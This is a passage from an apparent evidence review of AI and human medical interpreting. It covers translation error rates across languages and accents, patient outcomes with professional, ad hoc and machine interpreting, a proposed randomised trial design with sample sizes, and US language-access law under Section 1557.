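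The interpreters' results show how large this effect can be. The chance of at least one serious error in ten segments is 91% at the Amharic interpreter's error rate and 13% at the combined rate of the other five. For a patient assigned one of the six at random, the chance would be about 26%, well below the 39% in the table.

Some passages also seem to be hard for both the app and the interpreters. Feinberg and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the clinical errors of the two. Its statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of segments on which only the app failed and *c* is the number on which only the interpreter failed. The app failed on 28 segments and the interpreters on 4, so *b* − *c* is 24. The reported statistic is 24.00, which is possible only if *c* is zero, so the app also failed on all four segments on which an interpreter failed. Those passages may have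 been especially difficult, or the same back-translator may have mistranslated both versions.

These calculations include errors by the app or the interpreter that someone might then notice and correct. A patient who hears nonsense can ask again, so fewer errors will affect care than are counted here.

### The patient's side of the conversation

Feinberg and colleagues tested only what clinicians say, which earlier tests suggest is easier to interpret than what patients say. A 2023 comparison of three apps, cited by Singh and colleagues, used recordings from February 2021, so its numbers are out of date. It used 105 short phrases in each direction between English and both Spanish and Mandarin. Bilingual assessors accepted 62% to 84% of the apps' translations from English, but only 36% to 41% of those from the patient's language into English. They accepted every phrase from the professional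 interpreters.

Brandenberger and colleagues found the same imbalance in their 2023 role-plays with Google Translate in Toronto. Their test is most useful as evidence about catching mistakes. The script had 109 passages, and the app displayed a transcript of each in the speaker's own language. If the transcript was wrong, the speaker could stop and repeat the passage up to twice.

| Language | Correct first time | Correct after repeats | Wrong, and nobody could tell from the text |
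|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86.2% | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Arabic | 91.7% | 94.5% | 4.6% |
| Spanish | 76.1% | 93.6% | 3.7% |
| Mandarin | 84.4% | 87.2% | 11.0% |
| Urdu | 79.8% | 83.5% | 10.1% |

The app's first attempts were least accurate in Spanish, but most of the errors came from mishearing, and speakers could see and fix those. Its first attempts were better in Mandarin, but speakers could not see 12 of the 17 errors, because the app had heard the words correctly and then mistranslated them. A clinic that compared only first-attempt accuracy would have rated Mandarin as safer than Spanish.

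Some hidden errors were too absurd to do much harm. When an Urdu-speaking parent mentioned two or three extra nappies, the app gave the number in English as between one and 2,000. Other errors could go unnoticed. The app interpreted a feverish child's temperature correctly from Urdu only if the parent used English numbers, which not all Urdu-speaking families do. In Mandarin it could misinterpret "four" and "ten", particularly with a Taiwanese speaker. In Urdu it at first misinterpreted half of the 20 passages containing medical terms, compared with 14% of the passages in everyday language.

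The people watching the text were professional interpreters and clinicians, who had about three hours for each language. A worried parent would probably catch fewer errors, and one who cannot read would catch none. The test also didn't compare the app with a human interpreter, so it can't show how much worse the app was than a professional.

### Why the two main studies differ

Language explains part of the difference. LingualAI was tested only in Spanish, and in that language Google Translate made two serious errors in 14 segments while the interpreter made none. With so few segments, Google Translate's true serious error rate in Spanish could plausibly be from about 2% to 43%. A rate near the low end would be consistent with LingualAI's good scores for meaning.

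The kind of speech probably matters as much. LingualAI interpreted short scripted lines, while Google Translate was given the speech of doctors thinking aloud. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) tested a similar contrast outside medicine. Five commercial systems and 26 people (14 professionals and 12 advanced students) interpreted from English into Chinese while the speaker was still talking. The material was a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and a live interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, each in two parts. Two experienced interpreters scored the results, counting five minor errors as one major error.

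On the speech, the best system beat 22 of the 26 people on one part and 21 on the other. On the interview, the same system beat only three people on the first part and six on the second, though another system beat ten on the second part. Ding used only one speech and one interview, so differences between the speakers may explain some of the gap. But a medical consultation is much more like the interview than the speech, which is a reason not to rely on tests that use scripts.

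The interview also exposed errors that no human in the study made. Four of the five systems mistook "march", meaning steady progress, for the month. One system merged two speakers' words, turning "thank you for having me" and the reply "Not at all" into thanks for not having to attend in person. In a clinic, the same mistake could attach a patient's "no" to the doctor's question.

People and machines also made different kinds of errors. In the first part of the interview, the three best systems averaged 11 major distortions of meaning and 0.3 major omissions. The four people with the closest overall scores averaged 5.8 distortions and 5.5 omissions. This fits with LingualAI passing on completeness, and suggests that completeness is a poor test of safety. It is reasonable to infer that distortions are more dangerous than omissions, because they give the doctor wrong information that sounds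 complete rather than just less information, but Ding did not test what listeners understood.

The two medical studies also measured different things. Singh and colleagues averaged impressions of quality, while Feinberg and colleagues counted serious failures. A system that is excellent on most lines but dangerous on a few can get a high average rating and still do badly when serious failures are counted. LingualAI also had the advantage of a clean-up step designed for medical conversations.

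Finally, human interpreters vary widely in skill. Heldenberg, a co-founder of the company behind one medical interpreting app, reports in *No Barrier AI Outperforms Traditional Medical Interpreters in First Study* that the app scored 6.38 out of 7 on 91 English and Spanish sentences, while interpreters from two telephone agencies scored 5.59 and 4.93. The company chose the sentences and gives out the full results only on request, so this is a marketing claim. But some telephone interpreters plausibly do poorly, and a clinic should compare an app with the interpreters it actually gets.

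### Gaps between languages and accents

Feinberg and colleagues found a gap between two languages, Spanish and Vietnamese, and the other four. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is much less certain because they tested every language on the same 14 segments. They also grouped languages by how common they were among their own patients, so Arabic counts as "less commonly spoken" even though it has hundreds of millions of speakers worldwide and plenty of written material. Software still made serious errors in five of the 14 Arabic segments.

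In Toronto, by contrast, Arabic was among the languages with the best results. The speakers there used formal Arabic, which is common in writing and broadcasting but rarely spoken at home, and Brandenberger and colleagues report that results were worse with dialects. A good score for "Arabic" may therefore be a poor guide to how well the app would work for a patient from Morocco. The app also did well with standard mainland Mandarin and worse with regional varieties.

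Accents matter even when the language is English. In *OUVIA* (2026), Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues had 174 English speakers record requests of 40 to 60 words, about half of them on health. One of four freely downloadable systems translated each request into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers. After seeing the marks, the English speakers rated how usable the translation was, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.87 from White Americans, 3.48 from Black Americans and 3.35 from native Hindi speakers. Overall, the speakers rated only about half of the exchanges as usable.

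These ratings measure usefulness and don't include a human interpreter, so they can't be compared with the error rates above. Health requests scored somewhat better than everyday ones, which is mildly reassuring. But the participants read from prepared text, and patients in pain will be harder to understand. The accent gap also affects clinicians. Many doctors and nurses speak English as a second language, so an app that works well for one clinician may fail for a colleague.

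### How far the results carry over to newer systems

Products differ so much that no result applies to "AI" in general. Ding counted the equivalent of 7.0 major errors for the best system and 29.8 for the worst on the first part of the prepared speech, in tests run on the same two days in February 2026. Two of the five systems did worse than every human on all four recordings. In the Portuguese test, too, the choice of system had the largest effect on the ratings.

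General language models may do much better than older translation software. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan and had the three systems translate them from Chinese into Japanese. Eight medical interpreters scored 40 of the 2,450 remarks for accuracy, from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and 2 for both Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app.

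This study mostly tested written translation. ChatGPT and Google Translate received typed transcripts, and only UD Talk received speech, from a research assistant reading the transcripts aloud. ChatGPT's instructions also identified the speakers and the type of clinic. An investigator picked the 40 remarks after leaving out any that all three systems had translated identically, so the scores are not an error rate for a whole visit. The study did not include a human interpreter. Fourteen Japanese speakers also rated their satisfaction. According to the text, they preferred ChatGPT, but the high scores in the table are under UD Talk, probably because the columns are in the wrong order.

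UD Talk relies mainly on Google's translation technology, and 87% of its translations were identical to Google Translate's even though it had to recognise speech first. So with a clear reader in a quiet room, most of its weakness was in the translation. A better language model could fix much of that without a better microphone or better speech recognition. Ding reached a similar view of the stronger systems on the interview. Speech recognition caused only 18% of the best system's major errors there, compared with 80% on the prepared speech. Most of the other major errors in the interview came from failures to follow the context.

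GPT-4o is now an old model, and none of these studies tested Gemini 4 Live Translate, gpt-realtime-translate or Aure v2. Newer systems probably make fewer errors overall, so the 33.3% is best read as a measurement of one app in early 2026. However, they may not have improved equally in every language. There is little research on live speech, and the least is on the languages in which interpreters are scarcest. The best evidence here for Burmese is 14 segments, eight of which had a serious error, from a version of the app that Google has started to replace.

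## What happens to patients with professionals, with relatives and with AI

A mistranslated sentence harms a patient only if someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. Error rates are therefore an indirect measure of what matters to a clinic, which is whether patients understand their treatment, take the right dose and stay well after they go home. There is a fair amount of evidence on these outcomes for human interpreters, most of it from studies of past hospital records, but very little for AI interpreting.

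### Coming back to hospital

*Association between language discordance and unplanned hospital readmissions or emergency department revisits* (Chu, Wong and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies, most of them from the United States, that compared patients who preferred the country's main language with patients who preferred another. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means patients facing a language barrier returned more often. The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

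| Who came back | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adults readmitted within 28 or 30 days, all studies | 1.11 | 1.04–1.18 |
| The same, where researchers confirmed that interpreting was available or used | 0.90 | 0.77–1.05 |
| The same, where they did not say | 1.14 | 1.06–1.22 |
| Adults returning to an emergency department within 30 days | 1.07 | 1.00–1.15 |
| Children returning within 72 hours | 1.12 | 1.05–1.19 |
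| Children returning within 7 days | 1.02 | 1.01–1.03 |

These effects are small. *Associations between language, telehealth, and clinical outcomes in patients with cancer* reported a readmission rate of 14.2% among English-speaking patients. The pooled odds ratio of 1.11 would raise that to about 15.5%, or 13 more readmissions per 1,000 admissions. The rate among Spanish-speaking patients in that study was 18.4%, a much larger difference than the pooled odds ratio implies.

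The second and third rows of the table are the main reason to think that interpreters keep people out of hospital. Where interpreting was available, the extra readmissions disappeared. The difference between 0.90 and 1.14 is unlikely to be due to chance (a rough test on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.007). But the comparison is between different hospitals, and a hospital that checks whether its patients have interpreters may also be better at arranging follow-up appointments. The abstract attributes the 0.90 to four studies, while the results section describes four groups of patients from only two studies. Chu and colleagues also accepted evidence that patients had access to interpreting, so some of these patients may never have spoken through an interpreter.

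Nearly all of this research is observational. Patients who need an interpreter are also more likely to be recent migrants, to be poor or to face discrimination, and Chu and colleagues warn that any of these can affect care in the same way as a language barrier. Other biases probably make the language barrier look less harmful than it is. Patients who dread another visit without an interpreter may stay at home when ill. Hospital records also misclassify people, and the measured difference shrinks if they list patients with poor English as English speakers. This could easily happen with people like the Bern parents who overrated their German.

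Individual studies often find no significant link between language barriers and worse outcomes. Only 11 of the 31 studies of adult readmissions that Chu and colleagues reviewed found a statistically significant link. *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes* reports that most of nine studies found no link between limited English and readmission after surgery, and that only one of five found more complications. *Physician–Patient Language Discordance and Poor Health Outcomes* counts eight studies (53%) with a worse result on at least one clinical measure and five (33%) with no significant association. These counts are a poor guide, because a study would need more than 10,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.11. Most of the null results are to be expected from small studies of a small effect.

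### Mistakes by professionals and by relatives

Errors in the consultation itself are easier to measure. Flores and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 emergency visits by Spanish-speaking families in Massachusetts and found 1,884 interpreting errors, or about 33 per visit. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* breaks the errors down by who was interpreting:

| | Professional interpreter | Ad hoc interpreter | No interpreter |
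|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of errors that could affect care | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Share that were omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Share that were "false fluency" | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

False fluency means using a word that is wrong or doesn't exist in the other language. In the visits without an interpreter, doctors and parents presumably made the errors while speaking what they knew of each other's language. These percentages are shares of all errors, so they can't be compared with the third of passages in which Google Translate made a clinically significant error.

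Measured by the share of errors that could have affected care, an ad hoc interpreter was no better than none. Relatives may still help, because a mother with a bilingual cousin beside her may say far more than she would alone, and this measure doesn't count what goes unsaid. Training made a large difference among the professionals. Of the errors made by those with at least 100 hours of training, 2% could have affected care, compared with 12% for those with less.

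Flores and colleagues didn't assign the interpreters. Staff may have called professionals for the sicker children, or relied on relatives at night when everyone was tired. Errors also cluster by interpreter, so 1,884 errors from 57 visits are weaker evidence than 1,884 independent errors would be.

A later American study supports the same conclusion. HospiMedica's *Trained Medical Interpreters Can Reduce Treatment Errors* summarises the 2015 research, in which reviewers coded transcripts of consultations. Ad hoc interpreters were inaccurate in 54% of the coded units of speech, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video. Much of the difference came from ad hoc interpreters leaving things out or answering for the patient or clinician. The average visit contained 27 errors. Two doctors rated 7.1% of errors, or about two per visit, as moderately or highly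 significant.

Ad hoc interpreters vary widely, and so do their results. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, raters judged about half of all errors important enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The paper compares this with 63% in an earlier study by Flores and 22% in the 2012 study, and suggests that the mix of ad hoc interpreters explains the spread. When a relative is the only option, it recommends choosing one who doesn't live with the patient, because those who do tend to add things the patient didn't say.

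*Effectiveness of interpreters and other strategies for mitigating language barriers* (van Lent et al., 2025) makes the broadest comparison of the options, reviewing 26 quantitative studies published since 2013. A clinician who speaks the patient's language generally gave the best results, followed by a professional interpreter, and interpreters in person or on video did better than those on the telephone. Informal interpreters matched professionals only in research on patients' outcomes after surgery. Digital translation tools were good enough only for simple messages or phrases translated in advance. Because the studies go back to 2013, some must have tested very old software, so the findings on digital tools are less reliable than those on people.

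### What patients understand

Professional interpreters have their clearest effects on satisfaction and understanding. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* cites one study in which 93% of patients with professional interpreters said they understood and 96% were satisfied, compared with 18% and 24% of those with ad hoc interpreters or none. In another study, 74% of stroke patients with professional interpreters received care without a defect, compared with 62% of the others. The stroke result is more interesting because it concerns what staff did, whereas patients may overrate their own understanding.

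Randomised trials avoid most of the confounding, but they have mostly compared good options with each other. Odedra and colleagues describe a trial in a paediatric emergency department that assigned families to a telephone interpreter, an interpreter in the room or a bilingual doctor. Parents and doctors agreed about equally often in all three groups. In another study, parents understood the diagnosis better with video interpreting than with telephone interpreting. Such trials help a hospital choose a service, but they can't show how much better professional interpreters are than relatives.

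There is least evidence on physical harm. Evidence Aid's *Professional interpreters can help in the care of hospitalized children* summarises a review that found too few studies to determine whether professional interpreters reduce medication errors or adverse effects, or help families to follow treatment. It seems very likely that they do, given the difference in interpreting errors. Still, critics who ask for proof that AI interpreting prevents injuries are asking for evidence that research on human interpreters hasn't provided either.

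An interpreter also can't make up for a bad explanation. Odedra and colleagues found the most reports of risk at discharge. In one of their studies, 31% of discharge conversations took place without an interpreter, and families who had a professional interpreter were more likely to get full instructions. In another, parents were unsure of the diagnosis and of when to come back, with or without an interpreter. In a third, Spanish-speaking parents made more dosing errors at home, even after the researchers adjusted for income, health literacy and the language of the discharge instructions.

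### A randomised test of a machine-translated booklet

In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) took the unusual step of testing readers as well as the translation. They recruited 123 adults in London who could read Bengali and preferred to receive medical information in Bengali or Sylheti, a related, mostly spoken language. None took part as a patient. The researchers asked them to imagine helping a friend or relative newly diagnosed with myeloma, a blood cancer that the treatment in question can hold back but not cure.

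Each person read an Easy Read booklet about myeloma treatment. About half were randomly assigned a professional translation, and the rest got unedited Google Translate output. They then answered a question about the main goal of treatment and a true-or-false question about whether the medicines can cure myeloma completely. Only those who got both right were counted as understanding the aim of treatment.

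| | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal correct | 15 of 61 (24.6%) | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| "Can cure" correct | 24 of 61 (39%) | 29 of 60 (48.3%) |
| Both correct | 10 of 61 (16.4%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Critical errors in the booklet | 11 | 1 |
| Other accuracy problems | 19 | 4 |
| Translation examiners' mark | 51 out of 100 (fail) | 73 out of 100 (pass) |

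Almost everyone did badly on this test, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the machine matched the professional, though a vendor could present them as a draw. Guessing would get the true-or-false question right half the time, and neither group did that well. If the question about the main goal had four options, guessing would get both questions right 12.5% of the time, and the observed rates were barely higher. When readers take in so little from either version, the test can hardly detect a better translation.

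The sample was also small. The odds ratio was 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 3.07, which means the machine group could truly have done anywhere from about 12 percentage points worse to 14 points better. Hibbs and colleagues had no earlier data for planning a sample size and set no non-inferiority margin, so the result can't establish that the two translations were equivalent even on this question.

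Most importantly, safety depends on sentences that those two questions didn't cover. The English booklet says that the medicine will help to kill as many myeloma cells as possible. The machine translated this into Bengali as an instruction to the patient to kill as many as possible. A reader could answer both questions correctly and still be misled by that sentence or by another of the 11 critical errors. For a real patient, a mistranslated sentence about when to call the hospital could matter far more than knowing the overall aim of treatment.

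The researchers ran the test in April and May 2025. They chose Google Translate partly because UK health organisations use it through website accessibility software, and partly because earlier research had found that such tools handled Bengali better than large language models. Newer models may well have reversed that ranking, and a current system might make far fewer than 11 critical errors. But better machine translation would not raise the low scores on the professional version.

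The second part of the study suggests that a bilingual consent form can help. One to two weeks later, 91 of the volunteers completed a simulated consent consultation with a haematologist and a professional interpreter. About half received the usual English consent form, and the rest received one with a professional Bengali translation between the lines. Among people with the bilingual form, 27 of 45 (60.0%) understood the aim of treatment, compared with 16 of 46 (34.8%) with the English form. After adjustment for age, education, English and other differences, the odds ratio was 3.73, with an interval from 1.38 to 10.14. People with the bilingual form also felt more confident that they had understood. Their median score on the wider test was 4 out of 6 rather than 3, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

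This is a large effect for a printed form, although the wide interval means it could be a good deal smaller. Both groups had a professional interpreter, yet about two in three people given the English form left without understanding that the treatment would not cure the disease. Clinics that compare AI with human interpreters may therefore be comparing it with a low standard. The test doesn't show whether a machine-translated form would work as well, or whether any form would help patients who can't read Bengali.

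### What patients think of AI interpreting

For a study in *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal on healthcare delivery, researchers interviewed 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients in one US health system about AI and video interpreters. The patients first watched staged post-surgery follow-up visits, one with each kind of interpreter. They did not use AI in their own care. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) summarises the results.

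Most of the patients didn't want one kind of interpreting for everything. They liked AI for quick, routine conversations and valued its speed and privacy, but preferred a human on video for emotional or complicated ones. They worried that the software would miss dialect and feeling. They also complained about technical delays with video interpreters and wondered whether those interpreters passed everything on faithfully.

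No Barrier, whose app the patients saw, quotes one participant: "With AI I feel like no one else is listening." That could matter a lot to someone in a small community who might meet the interpreter at church. Whether anyone else can listen depends on what the company does with the recordings. Another participant doubted that AI would understand words specific to their country.

Patients' preferences are a reason to offer them a choice, but they are weak evidence of safety. A patient who speaks no English can judge whether the app was quick and polite and whether its Spanish sounded natural, but not whether the doctor heard the right dose. Kokorelias and colleagues report that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. Reassurance is welcome, but it would also make patients less likely to question a wrong answer.

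Few researchers have asked patients about AI interpreting. In May 2026 Lynch, Witt and Fernandez published a research agenda in *npj Digital Medicine* that calls for studies of how AI language services affect patients' trust and comprehension. According to *AI medical interpreters*, an account of the paper by the training company Specialist Language Courses, publications on AI in healthcare grew from about 11,500 in 2019 to more than 28,000 in 2024. Fewer than 0.4% mentioned patients' perspectives, and none of those also covered interpreting services.

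Lynch and colleagues used AI research assistants for this search, and "none" is probably too low. Feinberg and colleagues mention earlier clinical studies of translation apps, which relied largely on participants' own reports of satisfaction and of whether the consultation achieved its goals. But a patient and doctor can both be satisfied even if they misunderstood each other, and even a generous count would find very few studies.

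### No outcome trials and no recorded injuries

No published trial or cohort study appears to have followed patients after AI-interpreted consultations and measured medication errors, readmissions, complications or deaths. Odedra and colleagues searched the literature on paediatric emergency care up to December 2024 and found no study of AI translation of any kind. Even for written translation, Briva-Iglesias criticises evaluations for neglecting whether patients understand the text and act on it correctly.

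The medical literature also seems to contain no case in which investigators traced an injury to an AI interpreter's mistake. Some widely quoted figures are for errors that could have harmed a patient, whether or not they did. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a test of translated discharge instructions in which up to 6% of the Russian sets contained potentially harmful errors. Lynch and colleagues cite a similar figure of about 5%, according to Specialist Language Courses.

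The lack of recorded injuries is only mildly reassuring. Suppose an app leaves out the word "not" and a patient stops taking a blood thinner. If the patient has a stroke a month later, the hospital will probably record only that the patient didn't take the medicine. Neither the doctor nor the patient would have heard anything odd, and unless somebody kept the audio, nobody could check the translation. Hospitals often fail to note whether a human interpreter was present, so they are unlikely to note which version of an app a nurse used.

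It is also possible that injuries really are rare. Doctors repeat themselves, pharmacists check doses, and relatives notice when something makes no sense. Patients who would otherwise have no interpreter may be safer with a flawed one. The existing evidence can't show whether the apps seldom hurt anyone or whether their harms go unrecognised.

Find Trial's *AI HEALS* describes a project now under way at the Sloan Kettering Institute in New York, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that will narrow part of the gap. It compares three kinds of remote interpreting for cancer consultations: a human on the telephone who waits for each speaker to finish, a human who interprets while people are still talking, and AI that also interprets while people are still talking. The researchers plan to write 50 scripts, have actors play the patients, and measure clinically significant errors and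 time. This will be a better comparison of accuracy than most, but because the patients are actors, it can't show what happens to real patients after the consultation, such as whether they take their medicine correctly.

### A trial that would answer the question

A decisive trial would need real patients and three groups. In the first, staff would use AI at once, and the patient or clinician could ask for a human interpreter at any point. In the second, a professional interpreter would join by video within five minutes, and the trial would pay for this if necessary. The third would get whatever the hospital does now, including waiting, relatives, bilingual porters and gestures. Researchers would observe this group without steering anyone towards a relative, so no patient would get less help than before.

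Without the third group, a trial could show only that AI is worse than a prompt professional, which might be the wrong comparison for a clinic that doesn't have one. Without the second, AI could look good just by beating a very poor service. The clock should start when the patient arrives, so that any harm from waiting counts against the groups that wait. Patients who switch from AI to a human should still be analyzed in the AI group, because otherwise the AI results would leave out the hardest conversations.

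Randomising shifts would be more practical than randomising individual patients, because a nurse who used an app for one patient would be tempted to use it again for a patient in another group. Trials on this scale are feasible in hospitals. *Improving in-person interpreter utilization in complex care*, which tested AI that finds patients who need an interpreter, enrolled 1,421 admissions.

Choosing the main outcome is harder. *Evaluating professional interpreting services for patients with limited English proficiency* (Kulkarni, Flanagan and colleagues) notes that even for human interpreters, there is limited understanding of which objective measures are best. Readmission is objective and easy to collect, but it has many causes besides language. A better main outcome would be whether patients understand what they were told and act on it correctly at home. Two or three days after the visit,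 a bilingual interviewer who didn't know the patient's trial group would call, ask what the diagnosis was and which symptoms should bring the patient back, and have the patient show how much medicine they were taking. Patients would pass only if they got everything important right. A pilot would have to confirm that most patients with a professional interpreter can pass, or the trial would repeat the problem with the myeloma booklet.

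The secondary outcomes would be medication errors, return visits, readmissions, serious injuries and time to treatment. The researchers should also record the conversations, with consent, so that reviewers could link an injury to the sentence that caused it.

The table gives rough sample sizes for a 90% chance of a clear answer, using the standard formulas for comparing two percentages.

| Comparison | Assumption | Patients per group |
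|---|---|---|
| AI is less than 10 points behind professionals on understanding | Both truly 70% | 440 |
| AI is less than 5 points behind professionals on understanding | Both truly 70% | 1,770 |
| AI beats current practice on understanding | 70% against 60% | 470 |
| AI adds less than 3 points to readmissions | Both truly 18.4% | 3,500 |
| Detecting a readmission gap as large as the pooled one | 14.2% against 15.5% | 15,300 |

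The option in the first row is cheap, but its margin is too wide. If professionals are only 10 points better than current practice, an AI system could fall almost 10 points short of them, pass the test, and be hardly any better than relying on gestures and relatives. The margin has to be clearly smaller than the benefit it is meant to protect, so 5 points is the more defensible choice.

Patients on the same shift share staff, so each adds a little less information than an independent patient would, and some won't answer the telephone afterwards. Allowing 20% extra for shared staff and a 15% loss for unanswered calls raises the number of patients needed in each of the AI and professional groups from 1,770 to about 2,500. A current-practice group of 700 would be ample, making 5,700 patients in all, for one language or a few closely matched ones. If Spanish and Burmese were pooled, good results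 in Spanish could hide bad results in Burmese.

A trial of this size would be impossible for most of the languages in which interpreters are scarcest. For those languages, the useful comparison is between AI and current practice, and the hoped-for benefit is larger. If AI raised correct understanding from 60% to 75%, about 200 patients per group would be enough to detect the difference, before the same allowances. Several hospitals together could recruit that many speakers of Burmese or Somali, but probably not of Khmu.

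The software will change while the trial is running. Researchers could log every version, repeat a fixed accuracy test at each update, and stop using any version that scores lower than the one before. This would be more useful than freezing one version, which would make the results easier to interpret, but the vendor may have withdrawn that version by the time they appear.

Even 5,700 patients would be too few to show how often rare injuries happen. If none of the 2,500 people in the AI group was seriously harmed by a mistranslation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800. Finding out more would take a shared register of AI-interpreted visits at many hospitals, and recordings that the hospitals keep long enough to check when a patient comes back ill.

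## What the law requires and permits

In the United States, a federal rule requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter to a patient who needs one, and software almost certainly doesn't qualify. The law is much less clear about whether a hospital may use software when it can't find an interpreter or the patient doesn't want one.

The federal rule 45 CFR 92.201 implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare on several grounds, including national origin. The government treats failing to communicate in a patient's language as a form of national-origin discrimination. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the current version of the rule in 2024 and enforces it. The rule applies to anyone who receives federal health funding. Since 2024, HHS has counted payments from Medicare Part B, which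 covers doctors' services for older people, as federal funding, so few small practices fall outside the rule.

### The offer of an interpreter

The federal rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give each patient with LEP "meaningful access" to care. The duty also covers companions, such as a sick child's father. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and it must protect the patient's privacy and freedom to decide.

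When a patient needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. eCFR's *Definitions* requires tested proficiency, accuracy, impartiality, confidentiality, adherence to interpreter ethics and preservation of the speaker's tone and emotion. The definition never uses the word "human", but a vendor would have only a weak argument that good enough software qualifies. Software can pass a language test, but it is hard to see how it could follow a professional code, and LingualAI fell well short of certified interpreters on intonation.

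Hiring a human interpreter doesn't guarantee compliance either. An agency interpreter whose language skills nobody has tested also doesn't meet the definition, and CCHI's survey suggests that such interpreters are common.

Patients, including those who prefer AI for routine talk, may decline a free interpreter. But the rule lets a patient choose a relative instead only if the patient asks in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the relative out of the room. The relative must also agree, the hospital must document the arrangement, and relying on that relative must be appropriate. There is no equivalent procedure for choosing an app. A cautious hospital would adapt the procedure for relatives, because a patient who hears about the choice only through the app may not know that a free interpreter was available.

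### Whether the clause on machines covers speech

The rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Nguyen (2026) notes that many healthcare documents will meet at least one of these tests in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, an analysis for the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

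It is less clear whether the clause applies to a conversation. It refers to text, documents and translators, and a separate clause covers interpreters. However, the definition of machine translation covers "text-based" software, "sometimes with an option for audio input or output".

In the explanation accompanying HHS's rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), OCR says, in a rather garbled sentence, that the clause covers speech. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) read the clause the same way in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. If they are right, a hospital can't rely on an app alone to discuss a diagnosis or a dose. Nobody can review a live sentence before the patient hears it, so the hospital would need a bilingual professional to follow the conversation, and that person could interpret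 instead.

Nguyen concludes instead that the rules neither clearly include nor clearly exclude AI. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter OCR sent to healthcare organisations in December 2024, adds to the doubt. It leaves the audio option out of its summary of the definition and discusses machine translation mainly in relation to documents.

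The wording is even harder to apply to newer technology. A relay is text-based, with audio at both ends. A direct system such as gpt-realtime-translate isn't text-based, so its vendor could argue that the clause doesn't cover it. On that reading, a hospital would need human review for a relay but not for a direct system, which is harder to check, and OCR can't have intended that. OCR's statement about speech is the best guide to how it would enforce the clause, though a court might read the clause differently.

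A hospital that won this argument would still have to offer a qualified interpreter, and nothing else in the rule expressly permits machine interpreting. The dispute matters most when the hospital can do no more to meet that duty, because the patient has declined an interpreter or the hospital has looked for one and failed. It also matters for small exchanges, such as asking whether a patient wants another blanket. OCR gives substantial weight to how important a communication is, so using an app for these exchanges carries little legal risk.

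### Emergencies, and languages with no interpreter

In an emergency, a hospital may temporarily rely on an adult who isn't a qualified interpreter, such as a relative or a porter, if there is an imminent threat to someone's safety or welfare and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The qualified interpreter who eventually arrives must confirm or supplement what the stand-in conveyed. A hospital may use a child under the same conditions. The exception covers only people, so it doesn't expressly permit a hospital to use an app.

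Some organisations asked OCR for an urgent-care exception for machine translation. OCR did not amend the rule, but it gave an example. If an emergency medical technician must treat someone urgently and has no other language help, it "may be reasonable" to use machine translation while somebody finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the output as soon as practicable.

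In its December 2024 letter, OCR repeated the ambulance example and recommended warning patients about possible errors in machine-translated documents that the rule doesn't require a human to review. The letter added very little, because HHS had already given the example and recommended such warnings in the 2024 explanation. Nguyen nevertheless presents the letter as a departure from that explanation, in which OCR declined to make the warnings compulsory. The letter isn't binding, and a footnote describes it as advice on how HHS understands the law.

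The example is narrow and would not cover a child with a mild fever at 3 a.m., particularly if a telephone interpreter could answer within minutes. That does not settle whether the app would be the better clinical choice. The example also assumes that the app keeps a record someone can check afterwards. If it kept neither audio nor text, the interpreter who arrives would have to go over the important questions and instructions again with the patient. This is probably the better safeguard anyway, since it can correct a mistake before the patient leaves.

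OCR said least about the hardest case, in which there is no emergency but a provider can't find an interpreter for a rare dialect despite its best efforts. When a commenter asked what the provider should do, OCR discussed when a relative may interpret at the patient's request but did not answer the question. Elsewhere, in response to an example of a small rural provider looking for an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday, HHS acknowledged that a provider's location and the hour could affect which steps were reasonable. A hospital therefore has a respectable argument that it took reasonable steps if it called several agencies for a Khmu interpreter, recorded each failure and then used software with a warning, but it has almost no argument if it did the same for a Spanish speaker.

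### What has changed since 2024

All of these clauses of 45 CFR 92.201 were still in force on 20 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections the ruling did not affect, including those against national-origin discrimination. In June 2025 Gilberg, writing for MGMA, the trade body for medical practices, had asked OCR to announce before the 5 July compliance date that it would not enforce the new language-access requirements.

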